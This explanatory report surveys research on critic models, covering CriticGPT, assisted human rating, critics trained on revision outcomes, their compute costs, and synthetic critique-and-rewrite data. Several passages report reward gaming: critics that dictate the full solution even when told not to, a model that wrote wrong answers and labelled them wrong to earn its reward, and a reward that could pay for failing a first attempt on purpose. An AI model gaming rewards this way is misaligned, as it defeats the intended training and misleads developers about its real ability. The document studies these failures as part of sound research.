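CriticGPT nitpicked and invented problems less often than ChatGPT but much more often than people did. In one published sample, the task was to write a function that opens files only if they are inside a folder called "/safedir". The code checked whether the file's path began with those characters, so it would also have accepted a folder called "/safedir2". CriticGPT found this security hole. It also complained that the function opens files only for reading, although the task didn't ask for anything else, and somebody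 has to read and reject that comment.

More thorough reviewing still brings more false alarms in recent systems. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, had a model review short Python programs, including faulty ones that had passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones. A single reading flagged 10.7 percent of the faulty programs. Eight separate readings flagged 30.0 percent, but they also flagged 16.0 percent of the correct programs. Twenty readings by three families of models flagged 48.2 percent of the faulty programs and 36.0 percent of the correct ones. Part of the problem was that many task descriptions did not make clear what the program should do. Two models examined 57 faulty programs that all of these readings had missed, and judged that 44 had unclear descriptions.

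Trębacz and colleagues give a formula for deciding whether a comment is worth showing:

value = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of human verification − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

In an invented example, fixing a bug early saves $60, checking a comment costs $10 of a programmer's time, and a false alarm costs another $5 in distraction. A comment with a 50 percent chance of being correct is worth 0.5 × 60 − 10 − 0.5 × 5 = $17.50. At 15 percent, the value is −$5.25, so the reviewer should leave the comment out even though it may be right.

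For this reason, the later OpenAI reviewer misses some bugs in exchange for raising fewer false alarms. Programmers changed their code in response to 52.7 percent of its comments. Trębacz and colleagues make the opposite choice when automatic checks supply the reward for training a model that writes code. No person has to read those results, so they tolerate false alarms to catch as many mistakes as possible. McAleese and colleagues did not know the best balance for critics that help human raters. Finding it would have meant repeating the whole process of collecting ratings and training ChatGPT at each setting, which was too expensive.

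### Critics as assistants

If raters can reject false alarms more quickly than they can find faults, a person and a critic together might do better than either alone. Saunders and colleagues tested this on summaries in 2022. Their critic learned by imitating human-written critiques and used ratings only to rank its suggestions. Labellers looked for flaws in a summary of a text they had not read. Some worked alone, and others saw up to eight model-written critiques, which they could adopt with a click and then edit.

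Some of the summaries contained a deliberate flaw. The labeller who wrote each of these summaries described its flaw and later checked whether other labellers had found it. They found it 45 percent of the time with assistance and 27 percent without, but each figure has a standard error of 5 points, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. The labellers who wrote the flawed summaries judged 71 percent of the critiques from assisted labellers valid, compared with 73 percent from those working alone, so assisted labellers were not simply accepting more bad critiques.

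An earlier trial measured the time with different numbers of suggestions. The last column here divides the time by the number of critiques:

| Model critiques shown | Minutes per summary | Critiques found | Minutes per critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.27 | 0.74 | 8.5 |
| 4 | 5.82 | 1.06 | 5.5 |
| 8 | 6.26 | 1.31 | 4.8 |

Labellers given eight suggestions took the same time per summary but found 77 percent more flaws, which cut the labour cost of each critique by over 40 percent. The largest increase was in minor flaws, so the saving on important ones was probably smaller.

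Contractors who started from a CriticGPT draft often kept or deleted its comments but seldom added any. Their critiques were much more comprehensive than those of contractors working alone, but no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's own. They contained fewer nitpicks and invented problems than CriticGPT's. They beat unassisted contractors' critiques 60.4 percent of the time, compared with 62.8 percent for CriticGPT alone. Paying a person to edit the draft therefore reduced false alarms but did not help find more bugs.

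Assistance can also make raters worse. OpenAI acknowledged in *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) that trainers sometimes make labelling mistakes after seeing a problem the critic model invented. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) studied this risk in fact-checking in *Human-AI Complementarity*. They had a model check 1,918 sentences repeatedly and measured its confidence in each verdict by how often it gave the same one. The model was right 87.7 percent of the time. Replacing its verdicts on the 280 sentences where it was least confident with the majority vote of several people raised overall accuracy to 89.3 percent. When those people also saw web search results and quotations the model had selected, accuracy reached 91.3 percent. People judged only 15 percent of the sentences, which removed most of the labour cost.

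When raters saw the model's reasoning and verdict as well as the quotations, they did better on sentences where the model was right and worse where it was wrong, with no clear gain overall. A critique is similar because it also argues for a conclusion. With practice, the raters' unassisted accuracy on the full set rose from 75.1 to 82.7 percent. The quotations then no longer improved their judgements, and seeing the model's verdicts, reasoning and confidence made them less accurate than working alone. A developer who gives raters an assistant should therefore keep a group without one, to check that the assistant still helps.

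Other studies have found little or no benefit. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, asked people to judge answers from an early version of GPT-4 to questions outside their expertise. Reading arguments for both possible answers helped when the model was wrong but gave no overall advantage. In a second study, people became more confident in the model's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong. Tufano and colleagues, in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), gave some of their 29 developers a review by ChatGPT as a starting point. Those developers found more minor issues than developers without one, but they did not find a greater number of serious issues or save time.

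Extra material can slow reviewers down. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes a randomised trial at Meta in which reviewers who saw model-written repairs alongside the code spent 5.5 percent longer on it, because they felt they had to check the repairs too. The slowdown went away when the team hid the repairs behind a link that reviewers could open.

### Whether better critiques lead to better models

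OpenAI built CriticGPT to improve the ratings used to train ChatGPT. McAleese and colleagues showed that CriticGPT helps people notice more faults, but they did not test whether a model trained on ratings made with its help writes better code. The test would have required collecting ratings with and without the critic and training a model on each set, which they considered too expensive. They assumed that catching more bugs would lead to a better model, but warned that critics might introduce consistent biases into the ratings.

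The direct evidence that model critiques improve human ratings is weaker than the evidence that they help people find faults. In one experiment, contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions to a hard programming problem was correct, and they could not run the code. An early predecessor of CriticGPT, about the size of GPT-4, did not significantly help them. McAleese and colleagues suspected that the critic had too little compute, because they had sampled many solutions to find a suitable pair but gave the critic only one attempt at each. In a 2022 experiment by Saunders and colleagues, human-written critiques helped people choose the better of two answers, but any benefit from model-written critiques was too small to distinguish from chance. The team stopped the experiment because it needed too much labelling.

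Human ratings may also be the wrong target if a critique is meant to improve an answer. In *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, people preferred one baseline method's critiques to those of two others, but all three led to about equally good refinements. A rater can judge whether a critique sounds accurate and useful without knowing how a model will use it.

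## Critic models rewarded when the answer improves

A developer can test whether a critique is useful to a model by having the model read it and try again. If the new answer is better, the developer rewards the critic, and nobody has to rate the critique. However, the developer has to generate at least one new answer for every critique and score that answer automatically.

The answering model usually stays frozen during this training, which means that its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) do not change. It can therefore be a commercial model that the developer can query but not alter. Training aims to make this average as high as possible:

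E[R(revised answer)]

Here R is the score of the answer that the answering model writes after reading the critique.

### An early test with GPT-3

Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2023), in *RL4F*, trained a critic with 770 million parameters to help GPT-3, a model more than 200 times its size. They first fine-tuned the critic on example critiques. Then they used PPO to reward critiques that brought GPT-3's revised answer closer to a reference answer. For summaries and for plans of everyday activities, they measured closeness by the words and phrases the two texts shared. They also had GPT-3 put lists of words in alphabetical order, with this reward:

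1 − (word edits needed to reach the correct list ÷ length of the longer list)

If the correct list is "book, greek, house, mug" and GPT-3 leaves out "mug", one edit would fix it, so the reward is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75.

GPT-3 sorted 63.7 percent of the lists correctly without help. With a critic trained only on example critiques, the figure fell to 38.9 percent. A program had generated those examples by inserting errors into sorted lists, and GPT-3 did not necessarily make the same errors. Reinforcement learning adapted the critic to GPT-3's mistakes and raised the figure to 66.1 percent. But GPT-3 reached 65.9 percent when the researchers simply told it to improve its answer, so the trained critic was hardly better than direct refinement. With error-free critiques, GPT-3 reached 75.9 percent.

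The critic did better on plans, where the revised text scored 22.1 out of 100 for shared words, compared with 15.8 for direct refinement and 40.7 with human critiques. On summaries, all the methods scored similarly, and many of the critic's comments only repeated that the answer was wrong. The method also still needed human labour. For summaries, Akyürek and colleagues used human-written reference summaries and about 14,000 of the critiques that Saunders and colleagues had paid people to write.

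### Unit tests as the reward

Programming offers a better reward because a program either passes its tests or doesn't. But an untrained critic rarely writes anything that leads to a working program, so reinforcement learning has few successes to learn from. Xie and colleagues therefore began with supervised fine-tuning on critiques that a model wrote with access to the test results. If a program passed some tests, the model saw an input that had failed, the expected output and the actual output. If it failed every test, the model saw a hint to recommend starting again. They then removed this information from the training examples so that the critic would learn to write similar critiques without it.

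This stage made the critic's verdicts on programs more reliable but hardly improved the revisions. The larger gain came from reinforcement learning. For each problem, the answering model wrote four programs, and the critic wrote eight critiques of each. The answering model revised the program once per critique, and each critique's reward depended on the revised program's test results.

Both models were versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model with 32 billion parameters. On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, the answering model solved 7.9 percent of the problems on its first attempt. One revision guided by the trained critic raised this to 11.8 percent, and five rounds raised it to 16.2 percent. With GPT-4o, a commercial model, as the critic, the answering model solved 10.7 percent after one revision and 12.5 percent after five rounds.

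The untrained model also reached 11.8 percent when it could see the test results while writing its critiques. The trained critic did as well without seeing the test results, which matters because users rarely supply tests with their requests.

The critic also helped GPT-4o, although it was trained only with Qwen2.5-Coder. GPT-4o's success rate on CodeContests rose from 20.6 to 23.0 percent after one revision and to 25.5 percent after five. The gains were smaller on easier problems. On LiveCodeBench, another programming test, GPT-4o did better with critiques from the untrained Qwen model (35.4 percent) than with those from the trained critic (33.4 percent). Five rounds also add five critiques and five revisions, and the same computing could have generated more first attempts instead.

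### Advice in the middle of a task

An agent that searches for information or operates software can go wrong long before it produces an answer. Polezhaev and colleagues trained a critic to step in during the task. Their main test, MuSiQue, consists of questions that require two to four linked facts, which the agent has to find by searching. Training works as follows:

1. The frozen agent works on a task up to a randomly chosen step.
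2. The critic reads everything so far and writes G critiques, each with an analysis and advice.
3. For each critique, the agent continues from the same point to the end of the task, N times.
4. The critique's reward is the average result of those continuations.
5. The algorithm compares the rewards within the group and updates the critic.

In symbols, critique i earns

Rᵢ = (1/N) × (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_N)

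where each r is 1 if the agent completed the task and 0 if it failed. A critique that leads to success in three of four continuations earns 0.75. Unlike the two earlier methods, this one needs no example critiques to start from.

The critic and the agent it trained with were both versions of Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters. Polezhaev and colleagues then tested the same critic with three other agents. They also tried Kimi K3, a large model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, as an untrained critic. In this version of MuSiQue, the agent searches 20 passages supplied with each question:

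| Agent | No critic | Kimi K3 as critic | Trained 4B critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (used in training) | 21.6% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 28.4% | 36.0% | 41.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 46.6% | 41.1% | 55.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 38.6% | 30.2% | 51.0% |

Each figure has a standard error of two to three points. Every agent had a short limit on the text it could process and had to match a reference answer exactly, so the scores are not a general ranking of the models. Still, a small critic helped much larger agents, and an untrained large critic made the two strongest agents worse.

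The benefit was less consistent when the agents had to search Wikipedia. A critic trained for that setting doubled the original agent's success rate, from 10.4 to 21.1 percent, and raised Kimi K3's from 20.1 to 26.3 percent. The other two agents gained less than one percentage point. On simulated customer service for a shop, the same critic raised Qwen3.8-27B's success rate from 50.3 to 58.1 percent without further training, though the test had only 40 tasks. The critic trained on supplied passages lowered Qwen3.8-27B's success rate on a web-search test from 48.8 to 44.5 percent.

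Training the agent directly can work as well as adding a critic. When Polezhaev and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on MuSiQue, its success rate without a critic was 49.7 percent, slightly higher than the untrained agent's 46.9 percent with a critic. Direct training took 1,120 steps, compared with 2,000 for the critic, and didn't require running a second model afterward. Once the agent had stopped improving, a critic trained specifically for it raised its success rate to 63.6 percent. These results suggest that a critic is most useful when developers can't change the agent or when direct training no longer improves it.

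### Counting the rollouts

For each starting point, the number of outputs is easy to calculate:

Critic outputs = G

Continuations by the answering model = G × N

With 8 critiques and 4 continuations of each, one training situation needs 8 critic outputs and 32 continuations, plus the work that produced the starting point. The continuations usually take more compute than the critiques. If a critique averages 300 tokens and a continuation 2,000 (both figures are invented), the critic writes 2,400 tokens and the answering model writes 64,000, or 96 percent of the total. The continuations' share of the compute is even higher if the answering model is larger than the critic.

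A developer can save money by training the critic with a small answering model and using it with a large one. The results with Kimi K3 show that this can work, but the benefit varies across settings.

More continuations per critique make the reward less noisy. If a critique gives the agent a probability q of success, the variance of its measured reward over N continuations is q(1 − q) ÷ N. Halving the standard deviation therefore takes four times as many continuations. At q = 0.5, for example, it falls from 0.5 with one continuation to 0.25 with four. Polezhaev and colleagues compared one continuation with five and found similar final results, so they used one. Their 16 critiques per starting point needed 16 continuations, half as many as in the example above.

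The critic learns nothing from a group of continuations that all succeed or all fail, because every critique earns the same reward and the algorithm can't rank them. If the agent has a 10 percent chance of success whatever the critique says, and each of eight critiques gets one continuation, the continuations will all fail 43 percent of the time. At a 1 percent chance, they will all fail 92 percent of the time. Polezhaev and colleagues discard such groups and sample new ones, so the hardest tasks can take a lot of computing for each useful comparison.

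Xie and colleagues used eight critiques for each of four programs per problem and made two passes through 18,820 problems. That comes to about 1.2 million critiques, plus as many revisions and rounds of testing. Polezhaev and colleagues trained for 2,000 steps with a batch size of 128, which implies at least 256,000 critiques, and 16 times as many if the batch counts starting points instead of critiques.

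Neither study reports its total GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor). A day of training on the agent study's eight H100 processors would take 192 GPU-hours, or $480 at an illustrative price of $2.50 per GPU-hour. Training also required returning the environment to the same state before each continuation. Repeating the agent's earlier searches is enough when the set of documents is fixed. An agent that writes software would need a saved copy of its files and running programs for every branch, which adds to the set-up cost.

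*Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports the total training time for a related method that trains the answering model. A small student model learns from a larger teacher, and the student's wrong answers are critiqued and rewritten. Training a student with 1.7 billion parameters took 17.2 GPU-hours on A100 processors, which are older than the H100. The same method without critiques took about 41 GPU-hours because it ran for 80 steps instead of 40.

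The average step took about 170 seconds over the first ten steps and about 870 seconds over the last ten, mainly because the student's answers grew longer. Even for this small project, a developer who estimated the time for all 40 steps from a trial run of the first ten would have planned for less than half of the actual time.

### When the critic solves the task

If the reward depends only on the final answer, the critic can earn it by solving the problem and giving the answering model the solution. In experiments with mathematics problems, Polezhaev and colleagues found that after a few hundred training steps, the critic increasingly supplied solutions that the answering model could follow directly.

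The reward encourages the critic to write out the solution instead of giving advice. If a hint about the right method leads to a correct answer in three of four continuations, it earns 0.75. A complete and correct solution that the answering model always copies earns 1, the highest possible reward, so advice that leaves any chance of failure cannot do better. Wrong solutions earn 0, so further training teaches the critic to solve problems more accurately.

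The developer then pays to train a second problem-solver and to run both models on every query. Having the critic model answer the test questions alone can show whether this has happened. If it does as well as the two models do together, the answering model adds cost without improving the results.

Instructing a critic not to give the answer does not remove the incentive to do so. Xie and colleagues told their critic not to provide direct solutions, and Polezhaev and colleagues told theirs not to answer the question. Dictating the answer is harder in tasks that require new information, because the critic does not have the search results in advance, but it is still possible. In one web-search task, the critic advised the agent to return a particular paper title as the final answer. The agent had already found the title, so the advice saved it from searching further. Such advice can be legitimate,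 but a reward based on outcomes does not distinguish it from doing the agent's job.

### The need for a verifier

All the rewards described so far depend on a known answer, a reference text or a set of tests, which many tasks don't have.

Even a perfect verifier scores the answer rather than the critique, so a critic can earn the reward for a bad critique if the answering model ignores it and corrects its own mistake. Comparing several critiques of the same answer helps, because each has the same chance of benefiting from an unprompted correction. But with only one continuation per critique, the reward still depends heavily on luck. Polezhaev and colleagues also tried subtracting the agent's success rate without a critique from the reward. This required extra continuations and showed no clear advantage on 20 validation tasks.

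A reward for better revisions also does little to teach the critic to recognise when an answer needs no change. *Critique-RL* (2025) trains the critic in two stages. The first rewards it for correctly judging whether answers are right, using known answers. The second rewards helpful feedback while preserving the accuracy of those judgements. This is meant to avoid critics that recommend too few changes or too many. The method relies on the verifier to check both the judgements and the revisions.

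### Critics that suit one answering model

Answering models have different weaknesses, so advice that helps one may distract another. In the web-search tests by Polezhaev and colleagues, the 4-billion-parameter agent tended to answer before it had enough evidence, and suggestions for further searches helped it most. Qwen3.8-27B tended to keep searching after it had found the answer, and advice to stop helped it most.

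Training the answering model can also make its critic out of date. A critic trained with the original Qwen3-4B agent raised that agent's success rate by 25 points. After the researchers trained the agent on the task, the same critic added only 2 points, while a new critic trained with the improved agent added 14. The effect depends on the setting, since the old critic did slightly better than the new one when the agent searched Wikipedia. A developer who updates the answering model should still expect to retest the critic and perhaps pay to retrain it.

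A larger critic does not necessarily solve the problem. Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, replaced an 8-billion-parameter critic with a 32-billion-parameter one and kept the same 8-billion-parameter model to revise the answers. On a ten-point scale, a judge model rated the larger critic's comments 0.13 points better. But the answering model followed them 0.22 points less closely, and its revisions gained only 0.09 points more.

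One of their examples is a martial-arts story in which calligraphy was supposed to shape the plot. The smaller critic suggested adding a rival and strengthening the mentor's role, and the answering model did both. The larger critic recommended a coordinated redesign of the symbolism, characters' motives, climax, ending and dialogue. The judge rated this critique higher, but the answering model carried out only scattered parts of it. When the researchers gave the same critique to a larger answering model, the revisions improved considerably more.

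### Training the critic and the answering model in turns

Kim and colleagues propose training the critic for the model that will use its comments and updating both as that model improves. They applied this to creative writing and research reports, which have no verifier. The reward came from gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model with about 120 billion parameters. It read the prompt, the first answer, the critique and the revision, and considered four questions:

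- Is the critique accurate, specific and important?
- Did the answering model follow it?
- Did the part of the answer that it criticised improve?
- Do the critique and the revision still fit the prompt?

The judge then gave one overall score from 1 to 10, which served as the reward. A critique therefore received a low reward if the answer improved for some other reason, or if the advice was good but the answering model could not carry it out.

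Training ran for three rounds. In each, the critic wrote four critiques of each answer to 2,000 prompts and learned from the scores of the revisions. The updated critic then helped to produce 2,000 preference pairs, each consisting of a first answer and a revision that the judge preferred, without seeing the critique. The answering model learned from these pairs through direct preference optimisation. Both models started as Qwen3-8B. The final answering model wrote without any critic and scored as follows on WritingBench, a test of writing tasks:

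| Critic used to make the preference pairs | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| None (original answering model) | 72.3 |
| Untrained gpt-oss-120b | 75.4 |
| 8B critic, reward for the quality of the critique | 75.2 |
| 8B critic, reward for a better answer | 75.6 |
| 8B critic, combined reward | 76.0 |
| 8B critic, combined reward, trained in turns | 76.7 |

Learning from refinements made with an untrained critic produced about 70 percent of the total gain. Training the critic and updating it in turns added 1.3 points. The difference was clearer to human readers, who preferred the model trained in turns on 36 of 50 prompts and the one trained with a fixed version of the critic on 5, with 8 ties and one prompt without a majority.

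The critiques themselves also improved revisions. Before any training of the answering model, revising with a matching critique raised the score by 2.8 points, compared with 1.0 for revising without a critique and 0.6 for revising with a critique written for a different answer. Critiques helped more here than in Akyürek and colleagues' work on sorting, where direct refinement did nearly as well.

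Kim and colleagues tested whether a critic has to be trained with the same answering model it later helps train. They trained three critics, each with a different answering model, and used each critic to train Qwen3-8B. The critic trained with Qwen3-8B improved it by 3.6 points, compared with 2.8 points for the critic trained with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and 2.3 points for the one trained with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Most of the benefit carried over, so a developer could use one critic for several answering models and accept a smaller gain.

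The alternating method used no more training examples than the method with a fixed critic, which learned from 6,000 prompts and 6,000 preference pairs in a single stage. Over three rounds, training the critic took 24,000 each of critiques, revisions and judgements. The settings of Xie and colleagues imply far more critiques, about 1.2 million, but here the texts are longer and each reward requires a large judge model instead of a test run.

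Because the judge takes the place of the verifier, its preferences shape both models. Kim and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 score 800 revisions by the same criteria. The two judges agreed on a best critique for 89.5 percent of the prompts, so the ranking is unlikely to reflect the quirks of one model. Both judges could still share a bias, and the human comparison of 50 prompts is too small to rule that out.

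### One model that both answers and criticises

A developer can also train a single model to both answer questions and critique answers. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout*, did this for mathematics. The model wrote five answers to each question. If some were right and some wrong, the researchers stored one of each, and the model later wrote several critiques of the stored answers. A correct answer earned a reward of 1, and a critique earned 0.7 if its final verdict of right or wrong was correct. The model learned from its answers and critiques in the same training run.

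A model with 7 billion parameters trained on both answers and critiques averaged 59.3 percent on five mathematics tests, compared with 56.7 percent when trained on answers alone. Models with 3 billion and 1.5 billion parameters gained 2.8 and 2.2 points. The largest model also judged answers more accurately than one trained only to criticise, at 78.6 percent against 73.8. Training on critiques alone also improved the model's answers, though much less than training on answers did, which suggests that finding errors and avoiding them draw on some of the same abilities.

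Rewarding a critic for its verdict takes little compute because it needs no revised answer. But the reward is noisy, because a model that guesses will be right half the time, even if its explanation is nonsense. Yang and colleagues therefore added a reward for critiques that led to a correct revision, which improved both answers and critiques on MATH-500. They generated only one revision per critique to limit compute.

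Rewarding critiques alone created a different problem when the model criticised answers it had written during training. It appeared to learn to write wrong answers and label them all as wrong, which earned the reward every time. Training on both tasks discouraged this because wrong answers earned no reward. A fixed set of answers prepared in advance worked better for training on critiques alone.

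The combined method uses the same questions as ordinary training, and Yang and colleagues describe the critiques as something of a "free lunch". The critiques do require extra computing, because a question that yields both a right and a wrong answer can lead to ten of them on top of the five answers. The method also took longer to reach its best results, and it still needs a verifier. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers bought 1,885 example critiques from GPT-5, an OpenAI model, and kept the 1,339 that had the right format and a correct verdict. The comparison used the same training data for both methods but not the same amount of computing, so a developer with plenty of questions might get the same gain by training on more of them.

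## How synthetic refinement data are made, and their hidden costs

In most of the methods described so far, models learn from critiques and rewrites as they generate them, and the text is then discarded. A developer can instead store the text, filter it and use it for ordinary supervised fine-tuning. If models write everything, one example can cost less than a cent. But most of these datasets also depend on human work or a stronger model, and that price doesn't include those costs.

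### The procedure

Nearly every method follows some version of this algorithm:

1. Sample an answer from the answering model.
2. Have a model write a critique of the answer.
3. Have a model write a refinement after reading the prompt, the answer and the critique.
4. Check whether the refinement is better, using a verifier or a judge model.
5. Keep the example if it passes and discard it if it fails.
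6. Train a model on the examples that remain.

The last step depends on which part of the example the model should learn to write. Fine-tuning minimises −log P(target | input), so the model learns to write the target and only reads the input. The same stored example can therefore teach different things:

| Input | Target | What the model learns |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Refinement | To give a better answer at once |
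| Prompt and answer | Critique | To judge and criticise answers |
| Prompt and answer | Critique and refinement | To criticise an answer and then rewrite it |
| Prompt and failed attempt | Better attempt | To try again, without a written critique |

The last three add a running cost only if the developer wants the model to criticise or retry while it is in use.

### Constitutional AI and Self-Refine

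*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) used critiques and rewrites to make an assistant less harmful. The starting model had been trained to be helpful and would assist with almost anything. The model answered prompts designed to provoke harmful replies, criticised each answer according to a written principle, and rewrote it. In one example, the user wants to get into a neighbour's wifi and the model recommends an app. The critique is that this invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal, and the rewrite advises against it.

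The model repeated this four times per prompt, each time with a principle drawn at random from a list of 16. The 182,831 prompts therefore produced about 731,000 rewrites. Bai and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewrites from all four rounds without checking whether each was an improvement. They left the critiques out of the training text.

The critiques may not have been worth generating. Many were inaccurate or exaggerated, though the rewrites were still usually less harmful than the original answers. Criticising the answer first made small models' rewrites less harmful but made almost no difference for large models. The team kept the critiques partly because they make the model's reasoning easier to inspect.

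Fine-tuning on the rewrites made the model less harmful than the purely helpful assistant, but more harmful than one trained on human judgements of harm. It did better than the model trained on human judgements only after a second stage, reinforcement learning on preference labels from a model.

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) used critiques and rewrites without any training. One model answers, criticises its answer and rewrites it, up to four times, and each rewrite draws on all the earlier drafts and critiques. In one example, the model writes a program that adds the numbers from 1 to N in a loop. It then criticises the loop as slow and suggests the formula N(N + 1)/2, which it uses in the next version.

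GPT-4's score for writing a sentence with 20 to 30 required words rose from 15 to 45 percent, and the share of programs it sped up rose from 27.3 to 36.0 percent. On mathematical word problems, it improved only from 92.9 to 93.1 percent. Specific critiques worked best. When ChatGPT had to reverse the sentiment of a review, it scored 43.2 with specific critiques, 31.2 with generic ones and zero with none.

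Some of these gains may be overstated. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* that weak prompts for the first answers left more room for improvement. Four rounds of refinement can also add as many as eight generations to every query, with longer inputs each time. Training on the results could replace this repeated computation with a single round of training, provided the model learns the intended behavior from them.

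### Why past corrections can fail to teach correction

An obvious approach is to collect cases in which a model corrected its own wrong answer, and fine-tune it on them. Kumar and colleagues tried this with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. The model solved a mathematics problem, read an instruction saying that there might be an error in its solution, and wrote a second one. Nothing told it whether the first was right. They also tried pairing wrong solutions with separately generated right ones. These are the results on 500 test problems, with their own method, SCoRe, in the last row:

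| Training data or method | First attempt right | Second attempt right | Changed from wrong to right | Changed from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Successful corrections | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| Successful corrections, plus cases with both attempts right | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Wrong and right solutions paired | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
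| Wrong and right solutions paired, plus cases with both right | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

After training on its successful corrections, the model changed even more right answers to wrong ones than before. Every example had started with a wrong answer that needed changing, so nothing in the data trained the model to recognize when to leave an answer alone. Adding cases in which both attempts were right made it less likely to change its answers. With the paired data, this effect was so strong that the second attempt never turned a wrong answer into a right one or the reverse.

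Kumar and colleagues identify two causes. The first is distribution shift. The dataset contains mistakes the model made before training, but training changes the mistakes it makes. As fine-tuning on the paired data continued, the model got better at correcting the original model's attempts and worse at correcting its own. A stored set of corrections therefore becomes less useful as the model changes, and the developer may have to generate a new one.

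The other cause is behaviour collapse. A model can do equally well on the training problems by learning to correct mistakes or by giving its best first answer and leaving it unchanged, but only the first strategy teaches it to correct itself on new problems. Even with fresh data, the model still learned to repeat its first answer under ordinary reinforcement learning.

SCoRe trains in two stages. The first rewards a correct second attempt and penalises the model for changing how it writes the first, so the two attempts can't simply merge. The second stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus for progress:

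reward for second attempt = r₂ + α × (r₂ − r₁)

Here r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one, and α is a constant, ideally above 1. If α is 2, the second attempt earns 3 for correcting a wrong answer, 1 for keeping a right one and −2 for making a right one wrong. A wrong attempt followed by a right one therefore earns 3 in total, while two right attempts earn only 2, so the model could in principle earn more by getting the first attempt wrong. In practice, the accuracy of its first attempts rose from 52.6 to 60.0 percent.

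On a programming test, a second attempt raised the SCoRe-trained model's success rate from 52.4 to 64.6 percent. The benefit was smaller in mathematics, where ordinary reinforcement learning for a single attempt reached 61.8 percent. SCoRe's second attempt added less than three points to that, while roughly doubling the computation per answer. SCoRe is more useful when the developer already plans to sample many solutions and take a majority vote. With a budget of 32 solutions per problem, voting over independent solutions raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while generating 16 and having the model correct each one raised it by 10.5.

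RISE, a slightly earlier method, deals with distribution shift by collecting new mistakes in each round. In *Recursive Introspection*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had the current model attempt each problem, paired its failed attempts with a better answer, and fine-tuned on the result. The better answer came from a more capable model or was the best of 16 attempts by the model itself. Training also included imperfect answers, but gave more weight to answers with a higher reward.

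The source of the better answers made a large difference. These are results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, after one round of training:

| Model | Source of better answers | One attempt | Vote over five successive attempts | Vote over five independent attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | More capable model | 35.3% | 59.2% | 50.6% |
| Mistral-7B | Itself | 36.8% | 39.5% | 44.4% |
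| Llama-3-8B | Itself | 65.6% | 73.8% | 80.7% |

Mistral-7B learned to use its earlier attempts when a stronger model helped it. When the models taught themselves, both did better if they ignored their earlier attempts and the final answer was chosen by vote. Qu and colleagues expected more rounds to improve the self-taught version but didn't have the computing power to run them.

### Training on critiques, whole sequences and marked phrases

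Reasoning models, which write out long workings before they answer, often check themselves without finding or fixing anything. In *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) tried to improve this with self-critique fine-tuning. The model solves a mathematics problem and then criticises its solution. The researchers keep the critiques that reach the right conclusion, whether the solution was right or wrong, and fine-tune the model to write them.

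They compared this with fine-tuning on the same number of the model's own correct solutions. These are average scores on three mathematics tests and one science test:

| Model size | No further training | Trained on correct solutions | Trained on critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 42.0% | 41.7% | 42.5% |
| 7 billion parameters | 58.5% | 59.1% | 61.7% |
| 14 billion parameters | 68.1% | 68.6% | 69.8% |

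The training data contained no examples of answering a question directly, yet the two larger models answered questions better. This may be partly because a critique of a wrong solution also shows how to reach the right answer. For the smallest model, the benefit levelled off as the dataset grew from 1,000 to 6,000 examples.

The 7-billion-parameter model learned to correct more of another model's mistakes when trained on critiques from a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, than when trained on its own. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, the other model had solved 23.3 percent of the problems. Corrections raised this to 33.3 percent after training on the 7-billion-parameter model's own critiques and to 40.0 percent after training on DeepSeek-R1's, a difference of two problems on a 30-problem test. The best results came after a further stage of reinforcement learning in which GPT-4o scored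 the quality of the model's self-checking. This raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average on the four tests to 65.1 percent, but the method no longer relied only on the model's own judgement.

*CriticGen* (Du, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) trains a model on the whole sequence from scoring criteria to rewritten answer. To create the data, GPT-5 wrote scoring criteria for each answer. For each criterion, it then gave a score from 0 to 5, a reason, a suggested change and a rewritten answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the same answers independently, and the researchers kept an example only when all three models agreed on the score. Removing near-duplicates left 1.2 million examples.

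With GPT-5 as the judge, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on these examples improved 73.2 percent of answers and made 6.7 percent worse. Before this training, it improved 69.5 percent and made 10.8 percent worse. The gain is modest for such a large dataset, and GPT-5 also wrote the rewrites that the model learned to imitate. But the critiques did seem to matter. A 4-billion-parameter version improved 73.5 percent of answers when trained on the whole sequence, compared with 62.4 percent when trained only to produce the rewrite.

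The agreement filter checks the score of the original answer, not the quality of the rewrite. If all three models score an answer 2 out of 5, the example can stay in the dataset even if GPT-5's rewrite introduces a new mistake.

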